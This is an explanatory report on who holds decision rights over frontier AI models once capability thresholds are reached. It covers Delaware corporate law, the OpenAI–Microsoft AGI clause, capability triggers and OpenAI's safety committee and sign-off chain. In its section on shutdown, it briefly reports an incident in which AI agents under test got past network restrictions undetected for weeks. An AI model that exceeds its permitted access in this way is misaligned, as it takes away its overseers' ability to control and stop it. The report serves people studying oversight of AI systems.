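# Who decides about an AI model once it is judged transformative

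## The decisions at stake and who holds them by default

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause great harm or change how a society works. Several have published rules that apply once a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Someone must then decide whether to keep training the model, use it inside the company, release it, license it or shut it down. A decision right is the recognised power to make, block or reverse such a decision. In an ordinary company, the chief executive holds this right, under a board of directors elected by the shareholders.

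In some firms one person is chief executive, director and controlling shareholder. Companies, investors and scholars have therefore designed ways to transfer decisions about the most capable models to other people or bodies. These methods include contract clauses that take effect when someone declares that a model has reached a given ability, committees that can block a release, trusts that choose directors, golden shares (shares with little or no economic value whose holder can block specified decisions) and rules that require several separate parties to sign. All of them depart from ordinary company law, and their strength depends on how much of that law they leave in place.

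### Six decisions about one model

Public argument is mostly about release, but the company decides much earlier whether to continue training. A pause in training delays the model and costs money but rules out little, because the company can keep the partly trained model and resume later. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

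Using a model internally is a separate decision from releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they found that its governance appeared to be absent. They expect companies to use their best models for AI research, which would help the leading firm pull further ahead. They also expect companies to keep some models in-house permanently. A committee whose powers begin at public release would have no authority over those models.

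Public release and restricted access both let outsiders use a model while the company keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Under restricted access, the company also chooses the users, such as security firms it has vetted. It can later withdraw either kind of access, but it cannot undo what users have already done. Licensing or transferring the weights is harder to take back, since anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without asking. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can intervene beforehand.

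The last decision is shutdown, which means ending a running system or withdrawing a model from service. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the technical ability to stop a system from the institutional ability, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to act. Their example is an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents under test got past network restrictions. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, so any authority they had to stop the agents was of little use in the meantime.

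A company can assign these six decisions to different people or bodies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, lists continued development, internal use and deployment separately. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal models only in some cases.

### The chain from shareholder to model

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law sets the default for much of the industry. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) gives the task to someone else. This exception makes most of the mechanisms above legally possible, because it lets a charter give a particular decision to an outside body.

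Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the candidates with the most votes win unless the company has chosen a stricter rule. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director without giving a reason, with exceptions for boards with staggered terms and for directors elected by one class of shares. The directors hire and fire the executives. Launching a product is ordinary business, so executives decide on it unless the board has reserved the decision for itself, and shareholders get no vote. Shareholders do vote on some major transactions, such as a sale of substantially all the company's assets, but licensing one model would rarely qualify.

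Directors owe the company and its shareholders two fiduciary duties, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and the duty of care requires them to make informed decisions. Courts find a breach of the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if the board made it carefully and in good faith and most of its members had no conflicting interest. A board may therefore hold back a lucrative model on safety grounds, or release a risky one, with little risk that a court will rule against it. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so the people who want to launch an AI model may also supply most of what the board knows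 about it.

Share classes can change who has power throughout the chain of control. One share carries one vote by default, but the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* lets a company issue classes with full, limited or no voting power. If a holder has 15% of the shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote, that holder casts about 64% of the votes. Founders of some technology companies hold shares with extra votes like these. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture investors typically receive preferred shares, which come with board seats and often a veto over certain major corporate actions. The rights of a class may also depend on a finding by an outside person or body, so a company could issue a share that carries no vote until an independent panel finds that a model has crossed a threshold.

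Some AI companies are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. This permits directors to give up profit for the public benefit but hardly compels them to. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and they satisfy their duty to shareholders with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

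Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not users, employees or the public. Those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion, so only a handful of big investors could sue, whereas a moderately wealthy individual could do so once the company was listed. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

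### Advising, appointing, vetoing and deciding

Descriptions of AI companies often mention a body with "oversight" without specifying what it can do. Suppose a company plans to launch a new model on Monday morning. On Friday afternoon the model passes its safety tests, scoring just below the level at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. That evening, a tester discovers that several tests stopped early, so the scores may understate the model's abilities.

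An advisory committee can review the logs and urge the chief executive to wait, but the chief executive can launch anyway. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has this kind of power. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Advice still has some force, because directors who leave a written warning unanswered will find it harder to show later that their decision was informed.

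Suppose instead that a trust can appoint and remove most of the directors but has no say over the launch itself. To stop the launch, the trust must replace directors who refuse to act, and the new board must then overrule the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders with enough votes can act by written consent, without notice or a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. If the trust knew about the faulty tests and had willing replacements ready, it could sign on Saturday and the new directors could confer by telephone on Sunday. If the charter requires a meeting, shareholders must have at least ten days' notice, so notice sent on Friday evening would bring them together a week after the launch. The power to appoint directors is therefore more useful for influencing decisions about the next model than for stopping this launch. The best-known holder of this power is the Long-Term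 Benefit Trust, which elects directors of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

A veto is quicker, because its holder need not persuade or replace anyone. How well it works over a weekend depends on whether the rule treats silence as refusal or consent. If a launch requires the holder's signature, it cannot go ahead until the holder signs. If the holder has only a right to object, a company that sends the papers late on Friday may hear nothing by Monday and proceed. A veto also covers only the decisions the rule lists, so someone who can block public release cannot order new tests or stop engineers from using the model internally meanwhile. Some bodies combine powers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, says that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, the trust's approval was also necessary in certain special cases.

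The chief executive has the power to postpone the launch and can do so with a single message. The board can also postpone it, with slightly more trouble. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent, so a chief executive who is also a director can block this by withholding consent. The directors can instead meet by telephone and decide by majority vote. Under the default rules of the Delaware Code, five directors on a board of nine make a quorum, and three of those five can carry the vote.

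### Why "transformative" does not tell a board when to act

Each of these powers needs a trigger, the finding or declaration that brings a clause or policy into force. The best-known terms for very advanced AI make poor triggers. Transformative AI, for example, is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This definition is useful to forecasters, who think in decades, but a board cannot use it as a trigger because the effect would appear only after companies were using the model widely, and the board's decision to release the model would be one of the causes.

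Testing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also takes judgment, although the term is about ability. OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply that definition, directors would have to decide which work counts, whether to weigh it by hours or by wages, how to treat manual jobs and how large a share is "most". Companies' definitions also vary. Stix and colleagues quote OpenAI in 2023 on systems "generally smarter than humans", and Google DeepMind on AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. A model could meet Google DeepMind's description and fail the Charter's, which does not exclude physical work such as nursing or plumbing. None of these definitions identifies dangerous models, since a model that is bad at most jobs might still be able to break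 into a power company's computers.

Thresholds tied to one capability do better here. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

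OpenAI has already acted on this threshold. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. The next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. If the rule had depended on whether the model was AGI, it is hard to see what evidence could have settled the matter overnight.

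Someone still has to judge whether a measurable threshold has been met. "Many" and "well-defended" need interpreting, and OpenAI describes its findings on thresholds as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the result and would also write the standard that ends a halt. More exact numbers can delay that judgment. One test for Critical self-improvement in the 2025 framework is that AI speeds up progress between model generations to five times its 2024 pace for several months, which no one could confirm until those months had passed.

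### Five questions for any mechanism

Rosenbacke and colleagues require anyone who claims they can stop an AI system to point to a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested. The five questions below apply a similar standard to the design of a mechanism, with the ordinary company as the baseline for each.

1. Who judges the trigger? By default the company does, and its own launch depends on the answer.
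2. What can the holder do? The holder may advise, appoint, veto or decide, and may do so over one of the six decisions or all of them. By default the chief executive decides all six, within whatever limits the board has set.
3. Who can remove the holder? The board can dismiss the chief executive and the shareholders can dismiss the board. Where the chief executive also controls the shareholders' votes, the chain leads back to its starting point.
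4. Who can enforce the power? Shareholders can go to court over a breach of the charter, and the parties to a contract over a breach of its terms. A committee that exists only in a company's own policy is in a weaker position, since the company can usually amend the policy. OpenAI, for example, undertakes to present material changes in its governance framework to a board committee and to publish them within 30 days of making them.
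5. What happens if one named person leaves, or comes to serve the interests that he or she was meant to restrain? When a chief executive leaves, the board normally appoints another. A chief executive who stays and misuses the position is harder to deal with, because the directors who could step in depend heavily on what that same person's staff tell them.

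## Clauses that take effect when a capability is declared

Two companies can agree that their rights will change once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Such a clause needs a definition of the ability, a party to declare that a model has it, and a consequence. It usually also needs someone to verify the declaration, because the declaring party tends to gain or lose by it.

The best-known such clause was in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest early investor. From 2019, a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have denied Microsoft access to some of OpenAI's technology. The companies revised the clause several times and appear to have dropped it in April 2026. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never invoked it.

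### From "pre-AGI" technology to $100 billion of profit

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that announcement onwards. OpenAI later set out the rest of the rule on a web page about its corporate structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would determine when the company had attained AGI, using the Charter's definition, and nobody outside OpenAI had a say. Such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. On that wording, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had and lost only the AGI system itself.

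The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft had more to lose after it invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. Its access to the models ran to 2030, and only a decision by OpenAI's board threatened it. Goldman (2024) noted that by July 2024 the board had eight members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and was very different from an earlier board of six.

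A 2023 contract seems to have limited the board's freedom. In December 2024, The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this figure as an addition to the older test, which requires AI to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

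Profit is a poor guide to what a model can do. If OpenAI had a model that could break into power companies' computers and refused to sell it for that reason, the model would earn nothing. Under a profit test it would not count as AGI, and Microsoft's licence would still cover it. A company's most capable model may well be one that it does not sell. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that the solution came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. A harmless assistant that drafts emails for a billion subscribers, on the other hand, would count as AGI if profit were the whole test, because it could earn $100 billion over the years without doing any job better than a competent employee.

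If a model must pass both a capability test and a profit test to count as AGI, as in The Decoder's account, a harmless but profitable assistant would not qualify. But a dangerous model that had not met the profit test would not qualify either, because adding a second condition can only delay a finding of AGI. The profit test makes more sense as a guarantee for investors, since OpenAI could not cut off Microsoft's access until its systems could earn enough to pay the early backers in full.

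If the condition required actual profits, the clause would have had almost no time to operate, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, a year before Microsoft's access was due to end anyway. But the condition was only the "ability" to make profits, so a board with an optimistic forecast could have declared AGI while the company was still losing money. That may be why Microsoft reportedly still worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, October 2025).

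### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in which Microsoft held about 27%. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) summarizes the terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

The agreement also reduced the effect of a finding of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Three terms still depended on AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's licence and its right to host OpenAI's programming interface on its Azure cloud would stay exclusive until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification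 or through 2030, whichever came first.

This research category included models meant only for internal use, so a verified finding might have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's unreleased systems. But the category excluded model weights, and Microsoft kept its rights to those. How the two rules applied together is unclear from the published terms.

The companies do not seem to have appointed the panel. In November 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* found no named members, no criteria and no clear definition of AGI. TechRadar added that nobody had explained who would choose the experts. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The statement named no panel members, and the April announcement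 does not mention a panel. There is no public record that the companies have agreed on names, though they may have done so privately.

If OpenAI had declared AGI that winter, while the panel was empty, the companies would have had to choose its members in the middle of the dispute, when each could guess which candidates would favour it. They also did not agree on what the panel would be looking for. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made clear in a joint podcast that they shared neither a definition nor a timeline. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Altman said on another podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world had hardly noticed. Nadella's benchmark was a world economy growing at 10% a year. The clause was already due to take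 effect by Altman's standard, but might never have done so by Nadella's.

### The end of the clause in April 2026

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced most of what remained of their AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would go on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, however far its technology advanced, with a cap on the total. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

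| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until verification or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
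| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until verification | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The only open question is whether the companies changed the term on research rights. If they did not, part of the clause survives. The contract is not public, but it may become so. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a confidential registration statement for a possible share sale in June 2026. The public version of such a filing normally includes a company's most important contracts.

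The new payment terms depend on a date and a running total, which accountants can check without anyone having to decide what AGI is. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap on that total at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028.

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that he gave no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration to the same effect would have gone to a panel that may have had no members, with billions of dollars depending on its decision. His opinion had no effect on the payments under the April terms, which spared both companies an argument.

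### What a declaration was worth

OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. If the panel had verified AGI on 1 January of a year in which OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion, OpenAI would have kept $10 billion that it otherwise owed Microsoft. As a 27% shareholder, Microsoft would have indirectly owned $2.7 billion of that, so its net loss for the year would have been about $7.3 billion before tax. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights and, if the verification came before 2030, its access to research methods.

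The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models were subject to limits on computing power. A declaration would apparently have lifted these limits, the one thing Microsoft stood to gain from it. This mattered little at the time because the limits were well above the size of the leading systems.

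OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI, especially under the older terms. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. It had also promised that AGI would be "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", a commitment quoted in the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticised the company's plans. The nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise AGI, a decision other investors were unlikely to welcome. The clause was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations than as a right to exercise. Fortune describes it as a possible leverage point for ending or changing Microsoft's rights.

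When one company alone decides whether a capability has been reached, its judgment is suspect because the consequences give it a reason to declare early or late. OpenAI would have saved money by declaring AGI to Microsoft, so it had a reason to declare early. It loses time and revenue if it finds that a model has reached a dangerous level under its own safety policy, so it has a reason to declare that late. Most of the evidence is inside the company, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a finding is honest. Other contracts may add further incentives. Reuters cites a report that some of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI, in which case declaring AGI would help bring in money.

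A verification panel reduces the suspicion but takes time, because its members must agree on criteria, obtain access to the model, run tests and hear objections. Under the October terms, the revenue share continued during the review. In the $50 billion year, a six-month review would therefore have been worth $5 billion to Microsoft, giving it a strong incentive to ask for more tests. The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could not prevent OpenAI from declaring late or never declaring at all.

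More testing does not always settle whether a model has a capability. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model explores unfamiliar environments and works out what to do, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A panel would have had to decide which score counted, and each company could have hired an expert to defend the one it preferred.

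Delay is tolerable in a dispute about money, because a court can order one side to repay the other with interest. Delay is much worse when a model may be dangerous, because people would be using it while the panel deliberated. A clause meant for safety should therefore impose its restrictions first and let the verifier lift them. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical ability, though it was acting as its own verifier.

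### Triggers that outsiders can observe

Other industries have had to write contracts about uncertain events. Investors in catastrophe bonds, for example, receive payments for agreeing to cover an insurer's losses from a rare disaster. Early bonds had vague terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one bond covered. Reuters explains that the market has since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place, instead of total insurance losses or a government's declaration of an emergency. Similarly, companies that buy makers of experimental drugs often promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

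These triggers work well because neither party produces the result. The weather station would record the same wind speed, and the drug regulator would make the same decision, without the contract. OpenAI's expert panel, which the two parties were to appoint, would have existed only to settle the contract. A judge can also check a wind speed or an approval letter in minutes, but OpenAI and Microsoft might have been unable to prove in court that a model was AGI, even if both privately believed it was.

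An observable trigger may not match the event that matters. A bond that pays out at winds of 150 miles an hour pays nothing for a slower storm that floods a city. Insurers call this basis risk, and AI contracts have a lot of it. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, and the October 2025 agreement used it to set the limits on Microsoft. But better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, so models under a fixed limit can become more capable over time. Revenue is easy to audit, but a revenue trigger misses every model that a company keeps to itself. Companies can also avoid a known threshold, for example by training a model to just below it.

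A benchmark score is a more direct measure of ability. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, certifies scores on hidden test data and has set up an academic panel to audit its process. However, five AI companies sponsor ARC Prize, and a party to a contract might object to that. ARC Prize also warns that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI. A contract that used the score would be easier to enforce, but the parties would have to accept that it depended on a score and not on AGI itself.

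OpenAI has since proposed another measure. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman suggested in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th piece of a text with *N* pieces, then

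perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. An outside examiner could calculate perplexity from the model's probabilities, provided the text was new to the model and every company split it into pieces the same way or corrected for the difference.

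Perplexity is a general measure, so an examiner cannot tell from a score whether a model can break into a power company. Altman and Brockman also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which again requires judgment. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Moving money and moving control

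The Microsoft clause affected only licensing, one of the six decisions about a model, and never required anyone to stop training, testing or releasing one. Before October 2025, it still gave the nonprofit some real control, because its board could have kept AGI from Microsoft and off the market. The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to models beyond AGI, and Not For Private Gain calls the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss". The remaining dispute was largely about revenue, exclusivity and research secrets.

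OpenAI's founders had discussed a stronger rule, according to Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company. He testified in April 2026 that, in early talks about adding a for-profit arm, the plan was to limit its profits and end it once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk had an interest in giving this account. Such a rule would have moved control of the whole business, but someone would still have had to decide when AGI had arrived.

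OpenAI did publish one commitment of this kind, in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." This clause, usually called stop-and-assist, would move control in an unusual direction, from OpenAI to a competitor. If OpenAI honored it, the clause could affect training, release and licensing at once.

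The numerical example amounts to a forecast that the rival is more likely than not to have AGI within two years, but the Charter does not say whose forecast counts. OpenAI would have to estimate the progress of a competitor whose best models it may never have seen, and then judge that competitor's values. The estimate would also be hard to prove wrong. If OpenAI put the chance at 40% and the rival succeeded, the estimate might still have been reasonable.

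OpenAI also has a strong reason never to find that the condition holds, since it would then have to give up its own race for AGI. The words "before we do" make the commitment easy to avoid. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman personally believes, no rival can build it first and the commitment no longer applies. A declaration of AGI, which would once have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, could therefore free it from this commitment too.

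The stop-and-assist commitment has limited legal support. In their 2025 agreements with OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions". The group also notes that stop-and-assist would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not. A rival that qualified for help would have no contract to sue on until OpenAI signed one, and shareholders would seldom want to force their company to help a competitor.

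OpenAI has moved away from its stop-and-assist commitment. Its new principles, published in April 2026, do not mention stepping aside for another project (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). They refer instead to working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The Charter, including stop-and-assist, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The attorneys general could argue that OpenAI must honour the commitment, but they would probably have to persuade a court that the company had misjudged a competitor's chances.

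## A committee with the power to stop a release

A contract clause like Microsoft's can redirect revenue when a model reaches a threshold, but it cannot keep the model off the market. At OpenAI, that power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can halt a release even when the company's safety rules would allow it. According to its chair, it has formally asked for a delay twice.

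OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to advise the full board, six months after an earlier board had briefly dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee, so he helped review his own decisions. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent oversight committee that September, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair.

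### The nonprofit and its Class N shares

Since October 2025 OpenAI has had two main parts. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The public benefit corporation ("the company" below) trains and sells the models. At the restructuring, the nonprofit owned 26% of the company's ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion. It also controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. As long as it keeps those shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

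The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell the business or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, or rewrite its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. It does not need this approval to release a model. With the Class N shares alone, the nonprofit could stop a launch only by replacing directors, which is slow, whereas the committee can stop one directly.

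Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain explained in 2025 that this takes a two-thirds vote, and that they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%. If every share had one vote and the nonprofit opposed removing a cautious director, the removal would have needed about 90% of the remaining votes. Other investors could not have won without Microsoft, because together they held only 47% of the total. New investment changes these percentages.

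The nonprofit also has money at stake. Besides its shares, it received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the start, so it would have to reach roughly $5 trillion, growing about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The committee's members do not receive the extra shares, but the nonprofit they serve would have more to give away if the company grew fast.

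### What the California memorandum gives the committee

OpenAI made about twenty commitments to persuade the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded them in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a similar set that Delaware secured.

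Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against shareholders' interests as they usually would. This also applies when they respond to the committee. If the committee asked for a month's delay that would cost $4 billion in sales, the directors would have to ignore the lost sales.

Under the rule, a director thinking only of the mission can still vote for a quick release, if they believe that people will benefit from having a powerful model early or that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead. The paragraph covers the company's board and the committee but does not mention executives, and at OpenAI an executive normally decides whether to release a model. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, so the rule applies to him at least when he votes as a director.

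Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit. It also requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with practice before the restructuring. The word "effective" leaves open whether a launch must wait for the committee's consent or the committee has only a fixed number of days to object.

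Under paragraph 10, the chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information the board regularly receives, and any additional safety information it is given. If staff discover a problem and tell only the chief executive, paragraph 10 gives the chair no right to hear about it.

Under paragraph 11, OpenAI's committee can require "mitigation measures", including halting a release, even if the model is below the relevant risk threshold. In the earlier example of a model that scored just below a threshold on faulty tests, the committee could stop the launch until someone had rerun the tests. A committee that could act only above the threshold would have to prove the score was wrong before it could act.

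The memorandum is less clear about the committee's power over the other five decisions about a model. The committee oversees practices in "model development and deployment", a phrase broad enough to cover training and internal use. But the words "up to and including" could mean that halting a release is the most drastic measure it can order. In that case, it could ask for better security around a training run but not end the run.

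Paragraph 14 limits the overlap between the two boards. It required at least one more nonprofit director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. The nonprofit would then have two directors with no duties to the company, though the rest of a larger board could still outvote them every time.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these plans at the nonprofit's expense. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but sets no minimum period.

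### Who could enforce the veto

If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit could presumably sue under the contract. But most of the directors who would have to approve the lawsuit also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware do not have this conflict. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

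This is better legal protection than a company policy has, but it is slow. A court might order the company to respect the committee next time, but it could not undo a release. An attorney general would also have to find out about the dispute. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior people at the company and twice-yearly meetings with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that nothing is public about how often these meetings happen or what they cover.

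The most important documents about the committee are not public either. They include the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority, and the contract that contains the approval right, a copy of which OpenAI had to give California's attorney general. OpenAI also has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the term covers a new weapons-related contract, a cheaper way of monitoring models or a decision to train without readable reasoning. If OpenAI goes public, its filings could include the contract. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a listing.

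### The chain of sign-off

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how a decision reaches the committee. The latest published version dates from April 2025, six months before the agreements with the two states. The process starts with automated tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation with outside experts or laboratory studies.

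If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with a safeguard and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.

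The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designee. That person makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles disagreements among them. The group cannot block a decision by taking too long, because leadership may act without it. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could overrule it immediately and replace the members when their terms ended.

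The committee is weaker in the framework than in the memorandum. Under the framework, it has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board.

| Question | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | California memorandum, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose committee is it? | The OpenAI board's | The nonprofit board's |
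| What can it do about a release? | Review the decision and demand information | Approve it or halt it |
| Who can overrule the chief executive? | The board | The committee, on safety and security |
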